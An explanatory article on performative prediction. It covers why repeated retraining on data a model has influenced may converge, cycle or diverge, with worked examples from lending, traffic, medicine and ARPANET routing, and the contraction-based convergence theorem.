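# Oscillation and missing stable points when a model is repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced

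## Retraining on data that the model has changed

Performative prediction is a field of machine learning that studies models whose predictions change what they predict. A credit score can affect whether the borrower repays, and a forecast of light traffic can bring more cars onto the road. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The mathematical framework now in use comes from a paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), also called *Performative Prediction*.

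Developers usually respond to changed data by training the model again. If the new model also changes the data, repeated retraining may settle on one model, oscillate forever or diverge. In some settings, there is no model on which it could settle. Explaining why requires a few definitions, with a lender as the example.

### A lender's risk scores

Suppose a lender keeps a record of every past borrower. Each record z pairs some features x, such as income and the number of open credit lines, with an outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. A model is a formula that turns x into a predicted probability of default. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one record. Squared loss, for instance, is the squared difference between the prediction and y. Training means finding the θ with the lowest average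 loss.

When a lender acts on a model's scores, it changes the distribution that its later records come from, which textbook theory assumes is fixed whichever model the lender uses. An applicant with a high predicted risk gets a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and some people default who would have repaid at a lower rate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add a second effect, which is that applicants who know about the model may change their payment patterns to get a better score. The lender could perhaps deal with the first effect by giving the model the interest rate as an input, but Kehrenberg and colleagues regard the second as harder to fix.

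Self-fulfilling scores appear in real credit data, though the effect varies considerably between borrowers. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. An inquiry just outside that window counts separately and lowers the score by five points on average, while the credit report stays the same. The extra counted inquiry raised defaults by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative marks on their record, but had no effect on defaults among people with clean records. For the first group, Duarte and Fonseca attribute at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default to self-fulfilment.

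The interest rate alone may affect defaults less than the lender example suggests. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card. Cutting the annual rate from 45% to 15% lowered defaults over 26 months by 2.5 percentage points, against a base rate of 19%, and had no effect on the newest borrowers. Losing a job had an effect about seven times as large. So a lender's pricing probably changes its data only slightly, which makes the lender a case of mild feedback.

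Perdomo and colleagues represent all such influences with a *distribution map*, which assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of records that would result from deploying the model with those parameters. The map is causal, because D(θ) is the distribution the lender would see after intervening to set the parameters to θ. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

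The map has no memory, so it assumes that deploying the same model twice yields the same distribution, whatever happened in between. It also leaves out causes of change other than the model, such as a recession. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, whereas the basic framework assumes that it sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that refitting only to accepted applicants can misdirect retraining and undermine the guarantees that it converges.

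### Retraining and stable points

Two models now matter at once: the model under assessment and the model whose deployment produced the data. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that result from deploying model φ. The lender starts with some model θ₀, deploys it, collects records from D(θ₀), fits the model θ₁ that has the lowest loss on those records, deploys θ₁, and so on. In general,

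θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

This procedure is retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call *repeated risk minimization*. It is perhaps the most natural response when a model's accuracy slips, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes it as the way to cope in every application where predictions affect outcomes. The loop also occurs outside lending and forecasts about people. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, find it in language models that help to generate and select the examples for their own further training.

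The formula is an idealization because it assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution D(θₜ) and finds the exact minimizer. Real developers work from samples, so an estimation error in one round changes the deployed model and therefore the data for the next round. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that confidence regions that account only for sampling error in the latest round can contain the model that retraining is converging to much less often than their nominal level implies. The idealized version is enough to study whether retraining settles at all.

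A *stable point* is a model θₛ that is already the best fit to the data it produces:

θₛ minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.

Refitting on D(θₛ) returns θₛ, so a stable point is a fixed point of retraining. A developer who reaches one no longer needs to retrain, which ends what *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes as a runaway loop of shifting data and repeated updates. This can help a lot when deployments are limited. In an example from *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a big social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but manage only a few dozen deployments a year.

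Decision theorists encountered a similar instability in the 1970s, in problems where deciding on one option gives the agent evidence that another would be better. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a man hopes to avoid Death by being in either Damascus or Aleppo at midnight. Death is good at predicting where he will be, so whichever city he picks, he has reason to wish he had picked the other.

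### The model with the lowest loss

A stable point need not be the best model available. To say what "best" means here, Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* of a model as its average loss on the data that it itself produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The *performative optimum*, θₒ, is the model with the lowest performative risk. It coincides with the stable point when the model has no influence on the data, but in general neither optimality nor stability implies the other.

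To check whether the current model is stable, the lender fits the best model to the records now coming in and checks whether it has a smaller loss than the model in use. This compares all models on the same borrowers, at the interest rates the current model gave them. To check whether the current model is optimal, the lender would have to compare its loss with the loss each alternative would have if it were in use, when interest rates and therefore defaults would be different. Today's records don't generally contain that information. A developer can therefore verify stability from ordinary data, but verifying optimality requires knowing the distribution map across all the models under consideration. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data at hand never contradict the model, even though a model with smaller loss may exist.

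They also split the performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model in use and θ a candidate to replace it, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the candidate's loss under present conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this loss *learning*, and it is what machine learning has always done. The bracketed term is the change in that loss when deploying the candidate changes the data. A developer who lowers this term is *steering*, or pushing the population towards a state in which prediction is easier. Retraining acts only on the first term and does not take the second into account.

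"Optimal" in this framework means only lowest loss, so whether steering is good for the people concerned depends on the loss. Duarte and Fonseca find that a credit scorer that wants accurate forecasts would want to limit the defaults its scores cause. A scorer that wants to separate defaulters from non-defaulters would not, because that objective rewards scores for the defaults they cause.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

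Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads (Y = 1) with probability

½ + μX + εθX.

The forecaster's model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, where θ is the assumed strength of the link between X and heads. The term μX is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the forecast, and εθX is the part that the forecast creates. The feedback slope ε is how much the actual probability of heads rises for each unit rise in the predicted probability. In the lender's case, X = +1 could mark applicants with a poor credit history, heads could stand for default, and ε would measure how much a worse score raises the probability of default. The example here uses squared loss, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

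Once the forecaster deploys some θ, the real link between X and heads has strength μ + εθ. With enough flips, the least-squares fit recovers exactly this number, so each round of retraining follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ.

If retraining starts from θ = 0, a forecast that ignores X, the successive values of θ are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. They approach θₛ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, the value that the rule leaves unchanged. At that value, when X = +1, the model predicts heads with probability 0.75 and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

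Finding the optimum takes one more step. Part of the squared loss comes from the randomness of the coin, which contributes ¼ − (μ + εθ)². The rest comes from the mismatch between the real link and the assumed one, which contributes (μ + εθ − θ)². Adding them gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The table follows the retraining sequence and adds the optimum for comparison.

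| Deployed θ | Best fit to the resulting data | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 0.248 | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 0.2496 | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable point) | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimum) | 0.267 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is overconfident. When X = +1, it gives heads a probability of 0.833, while the actual probability is 0.767. The exaggeration worsens calibration, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than makes up for the calibration error.

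A forecaster who retrains would still abandon the optimum. On flips made under the optimum, the best fit is θ = 0.267, with a loss of 0.1789 against the optimum's 0.1833, so switching looks like an improvement. But once the forecaster deploys 0.267, the coin becomes less lopsided and the loss rises to 0.1860, worse than before the switch. Further retraining brings θ back down to 0.25, with a final loss of 0.1875. This is only about 2% higher than the loss at the optimum, and the increase comes from comparing models on flips made under only one of them.

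Hardt uses an equation of the same form for a video platform. A video's watch time is the sum of a part that depends on its quality and a multiple of the platform's prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. Under squared loss, each new model is then a fixed part plus the feedback slope times the previous model, as in the coin example.

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the coin has exactly one stable point. Retraining reaches it from any starting value, and the loss there is close to the lowest possible. Convergence is quick because the feedback is weak. When a refit moves θ, the real link moves by only a fifth as much, so each round reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was. General guarantees of convergence also require the data to respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

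## No stable point, an unreachable stable point, cycles and divergence

The coin responds to the forecast smoothly and weakly. If the data react abruptly to the model, there may be no stable point. If they react strongly, there may be a stable point that retraining never reaches, because successive models jump back and forth around it or move further and further away. A developer who sees only that each new model differs from the last can't tell these cases apart.

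### No stable point

Suppose a navigation app publishes a single number θ, its predicted probability that a certain bridge will jam at rush hour. If θ is at least ½, every driver avoids the bridge and it stays clear (y = 0). If θ is below ½, every driver takes the bridge and it jams (y = 1). The developer retrains the model every few weeks using squared loss. Perdomo and colleagues use the same example, without the bridge story, to show that stable points need not exist.

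The best fit is 1 if the bridge jammed every day and 0 if it never jammed, so retraining can produce only these two values. Deploying 1 keeps the bridge clear, which makes 0 the best fit. Deploying 0 fills the bridge, which makes 1 the best fit. Neither value is stable, so retraining alternates between them forever, and the loss is 1, the maximum, in every round.

A performative optimum still exists. The performative risk is θ² when θ is at least ½ and (1 − θ)² when θ is lower, so the lowest possible loss is ¼, at θ = ½. Retraining would immediately move the prediction away from this optimum, because the bridge is clear while the app predicts ½, and a prediction of 0 has no loss on those data. Once the developer deploys 0, drivers return to the bridge and the loss rises to 1. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, the two predictions with the highest performative risk.

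The stable point is missing because drivers' behaviour jumps at ½. If the probability of a jam instead fell gradually as the prediction rose, equalling 1 − θ, then ½ would be stable, because ½ is the best prediction for a bridge that jams on half of all days. Yet retraining from θ = 1 would still produce 1, 0, 1, 0. The alternating sequence alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a stable point exists. This matters when choosing a remedy, because more cautious retraining can find a stable point only if there is one. Randomizing between models can help even when behaviour jumps, because the average data then change gradually with the probability of deploying each model.

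### A stable point that retraining never reaches

In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the stable point is also the optimum, but retraining from any other point never reaches it. Let θ be a bet between −1 and 1, where positive values back one side and negative values back the other. The bettor loses y per unit staked, so the loss is yθ. Betting on a side worsens its odds slightly, so y = 0.1θ.

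If the bettor stakes nothing, then y = 0 and every bet has a loss of zero on the resulting data. The bet θ = 0 is therefore a best fit, which makes it stable. It is also optimal, because the performative risk is 0.1θ². But if the bettor starts with a stake of 0.01, then y = 0.001, and the best response to even this slight disadvantage is the maximum stake on the other side, θ = −1. That reverses the odds, so the next best fit is θ = 1, then −1 again, with a loss of 0.1 each time.

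With weaker feedback, such as y = 0.001θ, the bettor would lose less per round but would still switch between −1 and 1. This happens because the loss is linear, so even the slightest advantage makes it best to go to the edge of the permitted range. Squared loss is curved, so a small change in the data moves the best fit only a little. The general guarantee of convergence therefore requires a sufficiently curved loss as well as weak feedback.

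### Cycles and divergence

Even with a curved loss and a smooth response, retraining can fail if the response is strong enough. Hardt's equation for watch time provides a simple test case. Set the fixed part of the outcome to 1, and write f for the forecast and b for the feedback slope, which the coin example called ε. The outcome is then 1 + b·f, and so is the next forecast:

fₜ₊₁ = 1 + b·fₜ.

A stable forecast satisfies f = 1 + b·f, so it equals 1/(1 − b), unless b is 1, in which case no stable forecast exists. Each round of retraining multiplies the difference between the forecast and the stable point by b. The table starts from a forecast of 0.

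| Feedback slope b | Stable point | Successive forecasts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 2/3 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles at 2/3 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | cycles |
| −2 | 1/3 | 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 | diverges, switching sides |
| 1 | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | rises forever at a steady pace |
| 2 | −1 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 | rises ever faster |

In this example, retraining sets the next forecast to the outcome observed under the current one, so the error of each deployed forecast equals the size of the next step. When b = −2, the forecasts miss by 1, 2, 4 and 8 in alternating directions. A forecast of exactly 1/3 would have no error, but after any deviation from that value, however small, retraining moves the forecasts further away.

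A negative slope makes predictions self-defeating. Hardt's example is drivers jamming the route that an app recommends. A forecast above the stable point pushes the outcome below it, so the next forecast is too low, and the one after that is too high again. A positive slope makes predictions self-fulfilling, as when users click on the items that a platform ranks highly. A forecast above the stable point keeps the next outcome above it, so the forecasts move in one direction and never cycle. A developer might mistake this trend for real growth in watch time. When b = 1, every forecast is one unit too low, and raising it by one unit raises the outcome by the same amount.

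The sign also affects whether a stable point exists. If the outcome falls smoothly as the forecast rises, and the forecast can take any value, the two are equal at exactly one value. A self-defeating prediction therefore lacks a stable point only if something interrupts the smooth response, like the jump in the bridge example. A self-fulfilling prediction can lack one even when the response is smooth. At b = 1, for example, the outcome is always one unit higher than the forecast.

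The table's cycle needs a slope of exactly −1, since retraining settles if the slope is weaker and diverges if it is stronger. The size of the cycle also depends on the starting value. For example, starting from 0.4 gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6. More robust cycles arise when the response is strong near the stable point but the forecasts are confined to a limited range, which can turn divergence into a lasting cycle. A probability, for instance, has to stay between 0 and 1. If b = −2 and the forecaster may only choose values in that range, retraining gives 0, 1, 0, 1, while 1/3 remains a stable point.

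Several forecasts can also cycle together when none of them affects its own outcome. In the matrix version of Hardt's equation, a forecast for one item can influence the outcome for another. Suppose the outcome for item A is 1 minus the forecast for B, and the outcome for B equals the forecast for A. If the forecasts for A and B start at (0, 0), they move to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and then back to (0, 0). The stable pair is (½, ½). A developer who checked only whether each forecast affected its own outcome would miss this feedback.

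### Bad stable points, several stable points and outside drift

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of any model. In a version with simple numbers, θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ produces the data value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. (Losses can be negative here, and lower is still better.) For a given z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives 0.75, 0.5625 and so on, approaching the stable point at 0.

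The performative risk is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. With retraining, the risk rises from −0.25 to −0.141, then −0.079, and eventually to 0. As with the coin, each refit looks like an improvement until the developer deploys it. Switching from 1 to 0.75 appears to lower the loss from −0.25 to −0.281. Allowing θ to range from −10 to 10 would increase the gap in risk between the stable point and the optimum from 0.25 to 25, whereas in the coin example settling added only about 2% to the loss. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is good.

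A model can also cause harm without losing accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* studies medical models that harm patients through the treatment decisions they support, even though their predictive performance does not degrade after deployment.

Self-fulfilling predictions can have several stable points. Suppose a forecast of at least ½ that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail, while any lower forecast leaves it safe. This reverses the response in the bridge example. Both 0 and 1 are now stable. Retraining settles after one round, at 0 if the first forecast was 0.4 and at 1 if it was 0.6. The forecaster has no loss at either point, though the depositors would surely prefer 0.

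Successive models may also change because the world changes, whatever the developer deploys. For example, suppose a product sells one unit in odd seasons and none in even seasons. A forecaster who starts from 0 and fits each forecast to the previous season's sales will predict 0, 1, 0, 1 while sales are 1, 0, 1, 0. The table shows the same forecasts and outcomes for b = −1, but here the forecasts have no influence on sales. The forecaster could distinguish the two cases by keeping one forecast in place for two seasons, because seasonal sales would still alternate, while sales that responded only to the forecast would stay the same.

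Without such a test, seasonal change can easily be mistaken for feedback. Hardt shows that, in a constant environment, two rounds of retraining are enough to find the feedback slope b, because b equals the second change in the forecast divided by the first. For the seasonal product, this calculation gives −1, although the true slope is 0. Hardt also notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when the environment changes over time.

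Medicine has plenty of drift that models don't cause. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* mentions changes in patient populations, available treatments and ways of recording data, which can all make a model less accurate. The usual response is to update the model regularly. But if its accuracy fell because doctors acted on its predictions, updating treats the model's own effect as an outside change. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) argues that telling these causes apart will generally require more frequent observations of patients than developers normally have.

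### Cycles in deployed systems

No deployed machine-learning model appears to have been shown to cycle because of its own retraining. Cycling occurs in theory, in simulations, and in a well-documented case from network routing, although the engineers there did not train a model in the usual sense.

In lending, the closest evidence is a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset and assumed that applicants would adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. A lender then repeatedly refitted a logistic regression to the adjusted records. When applicants could adjust their features only slightly, retraining settled within a few rounds. When they could adjust them a lot, it failed to converge, and in a version with two features the successive models visibly oscillated. Because the applicants' reactions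 were assumed, the simulation doesn't show whether real applicants react that strongly.

Clinical risk scores could produce cycles because doctors use them to prevent the outcome they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patients' blood pressure does not fall, and the model then seems to have overestimated the risk. A developer who refits the model to these patients may conclude that they were never in much danger. If doctors then treat similar patients less, more of them will develop low blood pressure, and the next refit will raise the predicted risk again.

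Liley and colleagues work out when this would continue indefinitely. They assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention and that more intervention always lowers the risk. They also assume that every round brings new patients and each refit estimates the current risk perfectly. For any given type of patient, the new score is then a falling function of the old one, so there is exactly one stable score. If the function's slope at that score is steeper than −1, scores that start anywhere else end up alternating between two values.

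In one of their examples, doctors reduce a treatable risk factor in patients with scores above 50% and let it rise in patients with lower scores, because resources for treatment are limited. Under the same updating procedure, scores can then settle for some patients and cycle for others. Two patients in the example both start with a score of 62%. The first has a high level of the treatable factor (4 in the example's units), largely offset by favourable fixed characteristics (−3.5). This patient's calculated scores in successive rounds are 62%, 38%, 82%, 11% and 97%, and they eventually alternate between about 3% and 99%. The second patient has a treatable factor of 0 and a fixed part of 0.5, so treatment has less effect and the score settles at about 60%. An average over all patients could hide the first patient's swings.

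Even if the score settled, that would not make it a good guide to treatment. A stable score correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it, but Liley and colleagues show that acting on it generally does not minimize the number of bad outcomes for a given budget. They also find that a better method of fitting can perform worse in use, because the previous score has changed the patients' risks. A hospital might then reject the better method.

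A refit of this kind has taken place in Scotland, where the national health service calculates a monthly score, called SPARRA, for a patient's risk of emergency admission within a year. General practitioners can use it to plan care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, fitted the fourth version to records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors already had access to the third version. If that version had prompted effective care for people with some risk factor, the factor could look harmless in the new data, and the fourth version would underestimate their risk. As a precaution, the developers proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy.

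This deployed model has a plausible route to self-defeating predictions, but it isn't evidence of a cycle. The developers describe the third version's effect as a potential hazard and do not measure a swing in the scores. That version's coefficients stayed fixed from 2012, so the record contains only one replacement of this kind. It would take at least one more refit to see whether the predicted risks rose again, and even then outside drift could explain the rise. At the current pace of updating, a complete cycle could take decades.

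Traffic guidance updates far more often, but drivers still choose routes using travel times that are somewhat out of date, and by the time they arrive, others may have made the same choice. *Obscuring digital route-choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* analyses this in a simple mathematical model. Traffic flows remain stable against disturbances if the information delay is small enough, but longer delays can themselves cause congestion. Retraining also relies on outdated information, because its data come from the previous model. However, the study simulates drivers who react to reported conditions and involves no refitted prediction model.

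The best-documented instability comes from the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. From 1979, each node sent packets along the route with the lowest total delay, using each link's packet delay averaged over ten seconds. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain how this could go wrong when two identical links connected two regions. If most traffic was on link A, A had a long delay and B a short one. All the nodes recalculated their routes at almost the same time, so most of the traffic moved to B. B then had the long delay at the next measurement, and the traffic moved back. The swings continued until traffic fell, and at any moment about half of the capacity between the regions went unused.

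In July 1987, engineers changed how the network calculated link costs. They averaged each measurement with earlier ones, capped the cost that a busy link could report and limited how much it could change in one update. Between May and August, the round-trip delay during peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though traffic had increased by 13%. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the improvement to steadier routing and better sharing of the load, though the routes that the traffic needed had also become shorter. They illustrate the swings with the two-link example and a model of an average link based on the network's layout and peak-hour traffic. They do not plot a recorded cycle.

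This counts as retraining if the word is used broadly. The network used the average delay over the last ten seconds as a forecast of the delay after rerouting. That average is also the constant that best fits those delays by least squares, so the old rule amounts to retraining a model with one parameter per link. The rule is mathematically close to the recursion with a negative slope, but it provides little direct evidence about models that learn from many features and stay in use for months.

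In Khanna and Zinky's model of the average link, unlike in the linear recursion, the outcome depends on where link costs start. Under a heavy load, the old rule had an equilibrium, and costs that started close to it converged. Costs that started further away swung between their highest and lowest values, and a small disturbance could push a settled link into these swings.

The old rule worked well on a lightly loaded network. Few packets had to queue, so moving traffic onto a link barely changed its delay, and the last measurement was still a good forecast after the nodes had chosen new routes. Under a heavy load, the same change of routes could create long queues on one link and empty the other, so delays changed much more even though the nodes followed the same rule.

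## How sensitive is too sensitive

In the linear forecast example, retraining converges from every starting value only if the feedback slope is less than 1 in absolute value. A credit model has many parameters and changes a whole distribution of records, so it has no single slope to check. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a number ρ that combines how far the data move with the shape of the loss. When ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable point wherever it starts.

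### Sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity

The *earth mover's distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. If each distribution is a heap of earth, it is the smallest average distance you would have to carry the earth to turn one into the other. Suppose a new credit model raises the share of defaulters from 10% to 15%, and default and repayment are one unit apart. Then 5% of the earth moves one unit, so the distance is 0.05. If every applicant instead closes two credit lines, the distance is 2.

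The distribution map has *sensitivity* ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the parameters. The coin has a sensitivity of 0.2, the same as its feedback slope. The bridge has no finite sensitivity, because raising the forecast from just below ½ to ½ moves all the data by one unit, however small the rise.

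The other two quantities describe the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises with each parameter. A loss has *smoothness* β if changing a record by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. Perdomo and colleagues also require this limit when the parameters change, but their proof uses only the limit for records. Later versions of the theorem, such as the one in Lee and Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), drop the requirement for parameters.

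A loss has *strong convexity* γ if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2. With one parameter, this means that its slope rises by at least γ per unit increase in θ. In retraining, a change in the data tilts the loss. A slight tilt barely moves the lowest point of a steep-sided bowl, but it can move the lowest point of a shallow dish a long way.

For squared loss, (y − θ)², the slope with respect to θ is 2θ − 2y. It changes by 2 for each unit change in y or θ, so β and γ are both 2. They cancel in ρ = εβ/γ, which leaves ρ = ε. The same holds for the coin, so its ρ is 0.2.

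### One round of retraining

Write G(θ) for the model that retraining produces after θ. The central step in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is that, for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

To see why, let g be the average gradient on the data from θ, and g′ the average gradient on the data from θ′.

1. G(θ) has the lowest average loss on the data from θ, so g is zero there. For the same reason, g′ is zero at G(θ′).
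2. Now evaluate g at G(θ′), which is the best fit to the other dataset. Since g is zero at G(θ) and the loss is strongly convex, g must have a length of at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ at this point.
3. At the same point g′ is zero, so the length of g equals the length of g − g′. Both are averages of the same gradient, taken over different data. Carrying a record one unit changes its gradient by at most β, so the two averages differ by at most β times the earth mover's distance, which is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
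4. Together these give γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives the result.

If a best fit lies on the edge of the permitted range, the gradient of the loss there need not be zero. Moving into the range still can't lower the loss to first order, and Perdomo and colleagues show in their full proof that this is enough for the same bound.

A map that multiplies every distance by at most some fixed factor ρ below 1 is a *contraction*, and Banach's fixed-point theorem says that repeating a contraction always leads to a unique fixed point. If retraining is a contraction and the first round moves the model by a distance s, the next rounds move it by at most ρs, ρ²s and so on. These steps add up to at most s/(1 − ρ), so the models can't diverge or keep oscillating, and they approach a limit that retraining leaves unchanged. There can't be two such limits, because retraining would have to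 shrink the distance between them while leaving both unchanged.

A developer who knows ρ can also use this argument to decide when to stop retraining. After a step of size s, the stable point is at most sρ/(1 − ρ) away. If ρ = 0.5, for instance, the stable point is at most s away.

Developers rarely know ρ, because ε covers every pair of models they might deploy. Past steps give only a lower bound. If one step was 1.3 times as long as the one before, ρ is at least 1.3. But shrinking steps don't prove that ρ is below 1, since the data might be more sensitive to models that the developers haven't tried.

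### How many rounds it takes

Suppose ρ is 0.8, the first model is one unit away from the stable point, and the developer wants to get within 0.01. After t rounds the distance is at most 0.8ᵗ, which first falls below 0.01 at t = 21. Perdomo and colleagues' simpler formula, log(100)/(1 − 0.8), gives a more cautious 24 rounds. If the developer refits the model once a month, 21 rounds take almost two years.

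The number of rounds depends heavily on ρ. At 0.2, three rounds are enough, while at 0.99 it can take 459, or almost 13 years at 36 deployments a year. A better proof could not improve these figures in general. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that some problems satisfy all the assumptions and still have a distance from the stable point that shrinks no faster than ρᵗ. In the linear forecast, for example, each round multiplies that distance by exactly b.

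All this assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires ρ to be below ½, and it promises only that the model will, with high probability, converge to within a chosen distance δ of the stable point. The number of records it requires per round grows in proportion to 1/δᵐ, where m is the number of values in a record. With ten features and one outcome, m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the requirement by 2¹¹, or 2,048. That many records are enough even in the worst case, so a real lender may need far fewer.

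### Counterexamples for each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold. It can fail in the bridge example because there is no finite ε. In the linear bet, the loss isn't strongly convex, and retraining flips between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is.

Perdomo and colleagues' example without smoothness adds a penalty with a kink to a strongly convex loss:

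C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)².

The outcome is y = εθ. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40, starting from θ = 2 gives y = 0.2. Because C is large, the best fit must minimize the kinked term, which requires θ to be −5 or less. Of those values, −5 is the closest to 1 and so has the lowest quadratic term. Deploying −5 gives y = −0.5, and now the kinked term is lowest when θ is at least 2. The best fit is 2 again, so retraining alternates between 2 and −5 forever.

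No finite β exists here, because a tiny change in y at the kink makes the gradient jump. Rounding off the kink would not restore the guarantee, because the gradient elsewhere still changes by 40 for each unit of y, so β would be at least 40 and ρ at least 4.

Retraining can also fail when the loss is smooth and strongly convex but ε is too large. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of squared loss with the outcome 1 + εθ, which is the linear forecast with a positive slope. Here β equals γ, so the threshold is ε = 1, and retraining diverges even slightly above it. With ε = 1.1, the stable point is −10, but forecasts that start from 0 reach 15.9 after ten rounds and about 1,164 after fifty.

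### Settling when ρ is above 1

Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions necessary as well as sufficient. This means no weaker limit on ε, β and γ alone could guarantee convergence for every problem with those values. A particular problem can still converge with a ρ far above 1, because ρ describes the largest change in the data anywhere, in any direction.

The value of ρ also doesn't show the sign of the feedback. In the linear forecast, ρ is 2 whether b is 2 or −2, but the forecasts switch sides only when b is negative. When ρ is 0.9, the forecasts approach the stable point from one side if b is 0.9 and alternate around it in ever smaller swings if b is −0.9. A developer who sees a few alternating models therefore can't conclude that retraining has failed.

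Direction matters when there are several parameters. Suppose a platform predicts watch times for a film and its trailer. People always watch the trailer for 1 minute. The film's watch time is 1 minute plus twice the trailer's forecast, because the platform advertises the film to more people when it expects the trailer to do well. In matrix form, the new forecasts are s + Bf, where f lists the old forecasts for the film and the trailer, s = (1, 1) and

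B = [[0, 2], [0, 0]].

Raising the trailer's forecast by one unit moves the data by two, so ε = 2. With squared loss, ρ is also 2. Yet forecasts that start at (0, 0) move to (1, 1) and then to (3, 1), where they stay. ρ is above 1 because an error can double in one round. For example, forecasts that start at (3, 2) move to (5, 1), twice as far from the stable point, but then reach (3, 1) in the next round. The trailer's forecast influences the film's, but nothing feeds back to the trailer, so an error can grow once before it disappears.

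For linear feedback with finitely many parameters, Hardt proves that retraining converges from every start exactly when the *spectral radius* of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius determines whether errors grow or fade over many rounds, while ρ measures the most an error can grow in a single round. Both eigenvalues are 0 here, so retraining converges from every start.

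If the film's forecast also changed the trailer's watch time, by c minutes per unit, this would create a feedback loop with a spectral radius of √(2|c|). At c = 0.1, the spectral radius is 0.45 and retraining settles. At c = 0.5, it is 1 and retraining generally doesn't settle. At c = 1, the forecasts diverge, even though ρ = 2 in all three cases.

Whether the test succeeds also depends on how the distance between models is measured. For the original film and trailer, if differences in the trailer's forecast count four times as much as differences in the film's, the same retraining map at least halves every distance. Banach's theorem then applies, although it does not with the ordinary distance. A failed test may therefore only mean that the developer chose an unhelpful distance.

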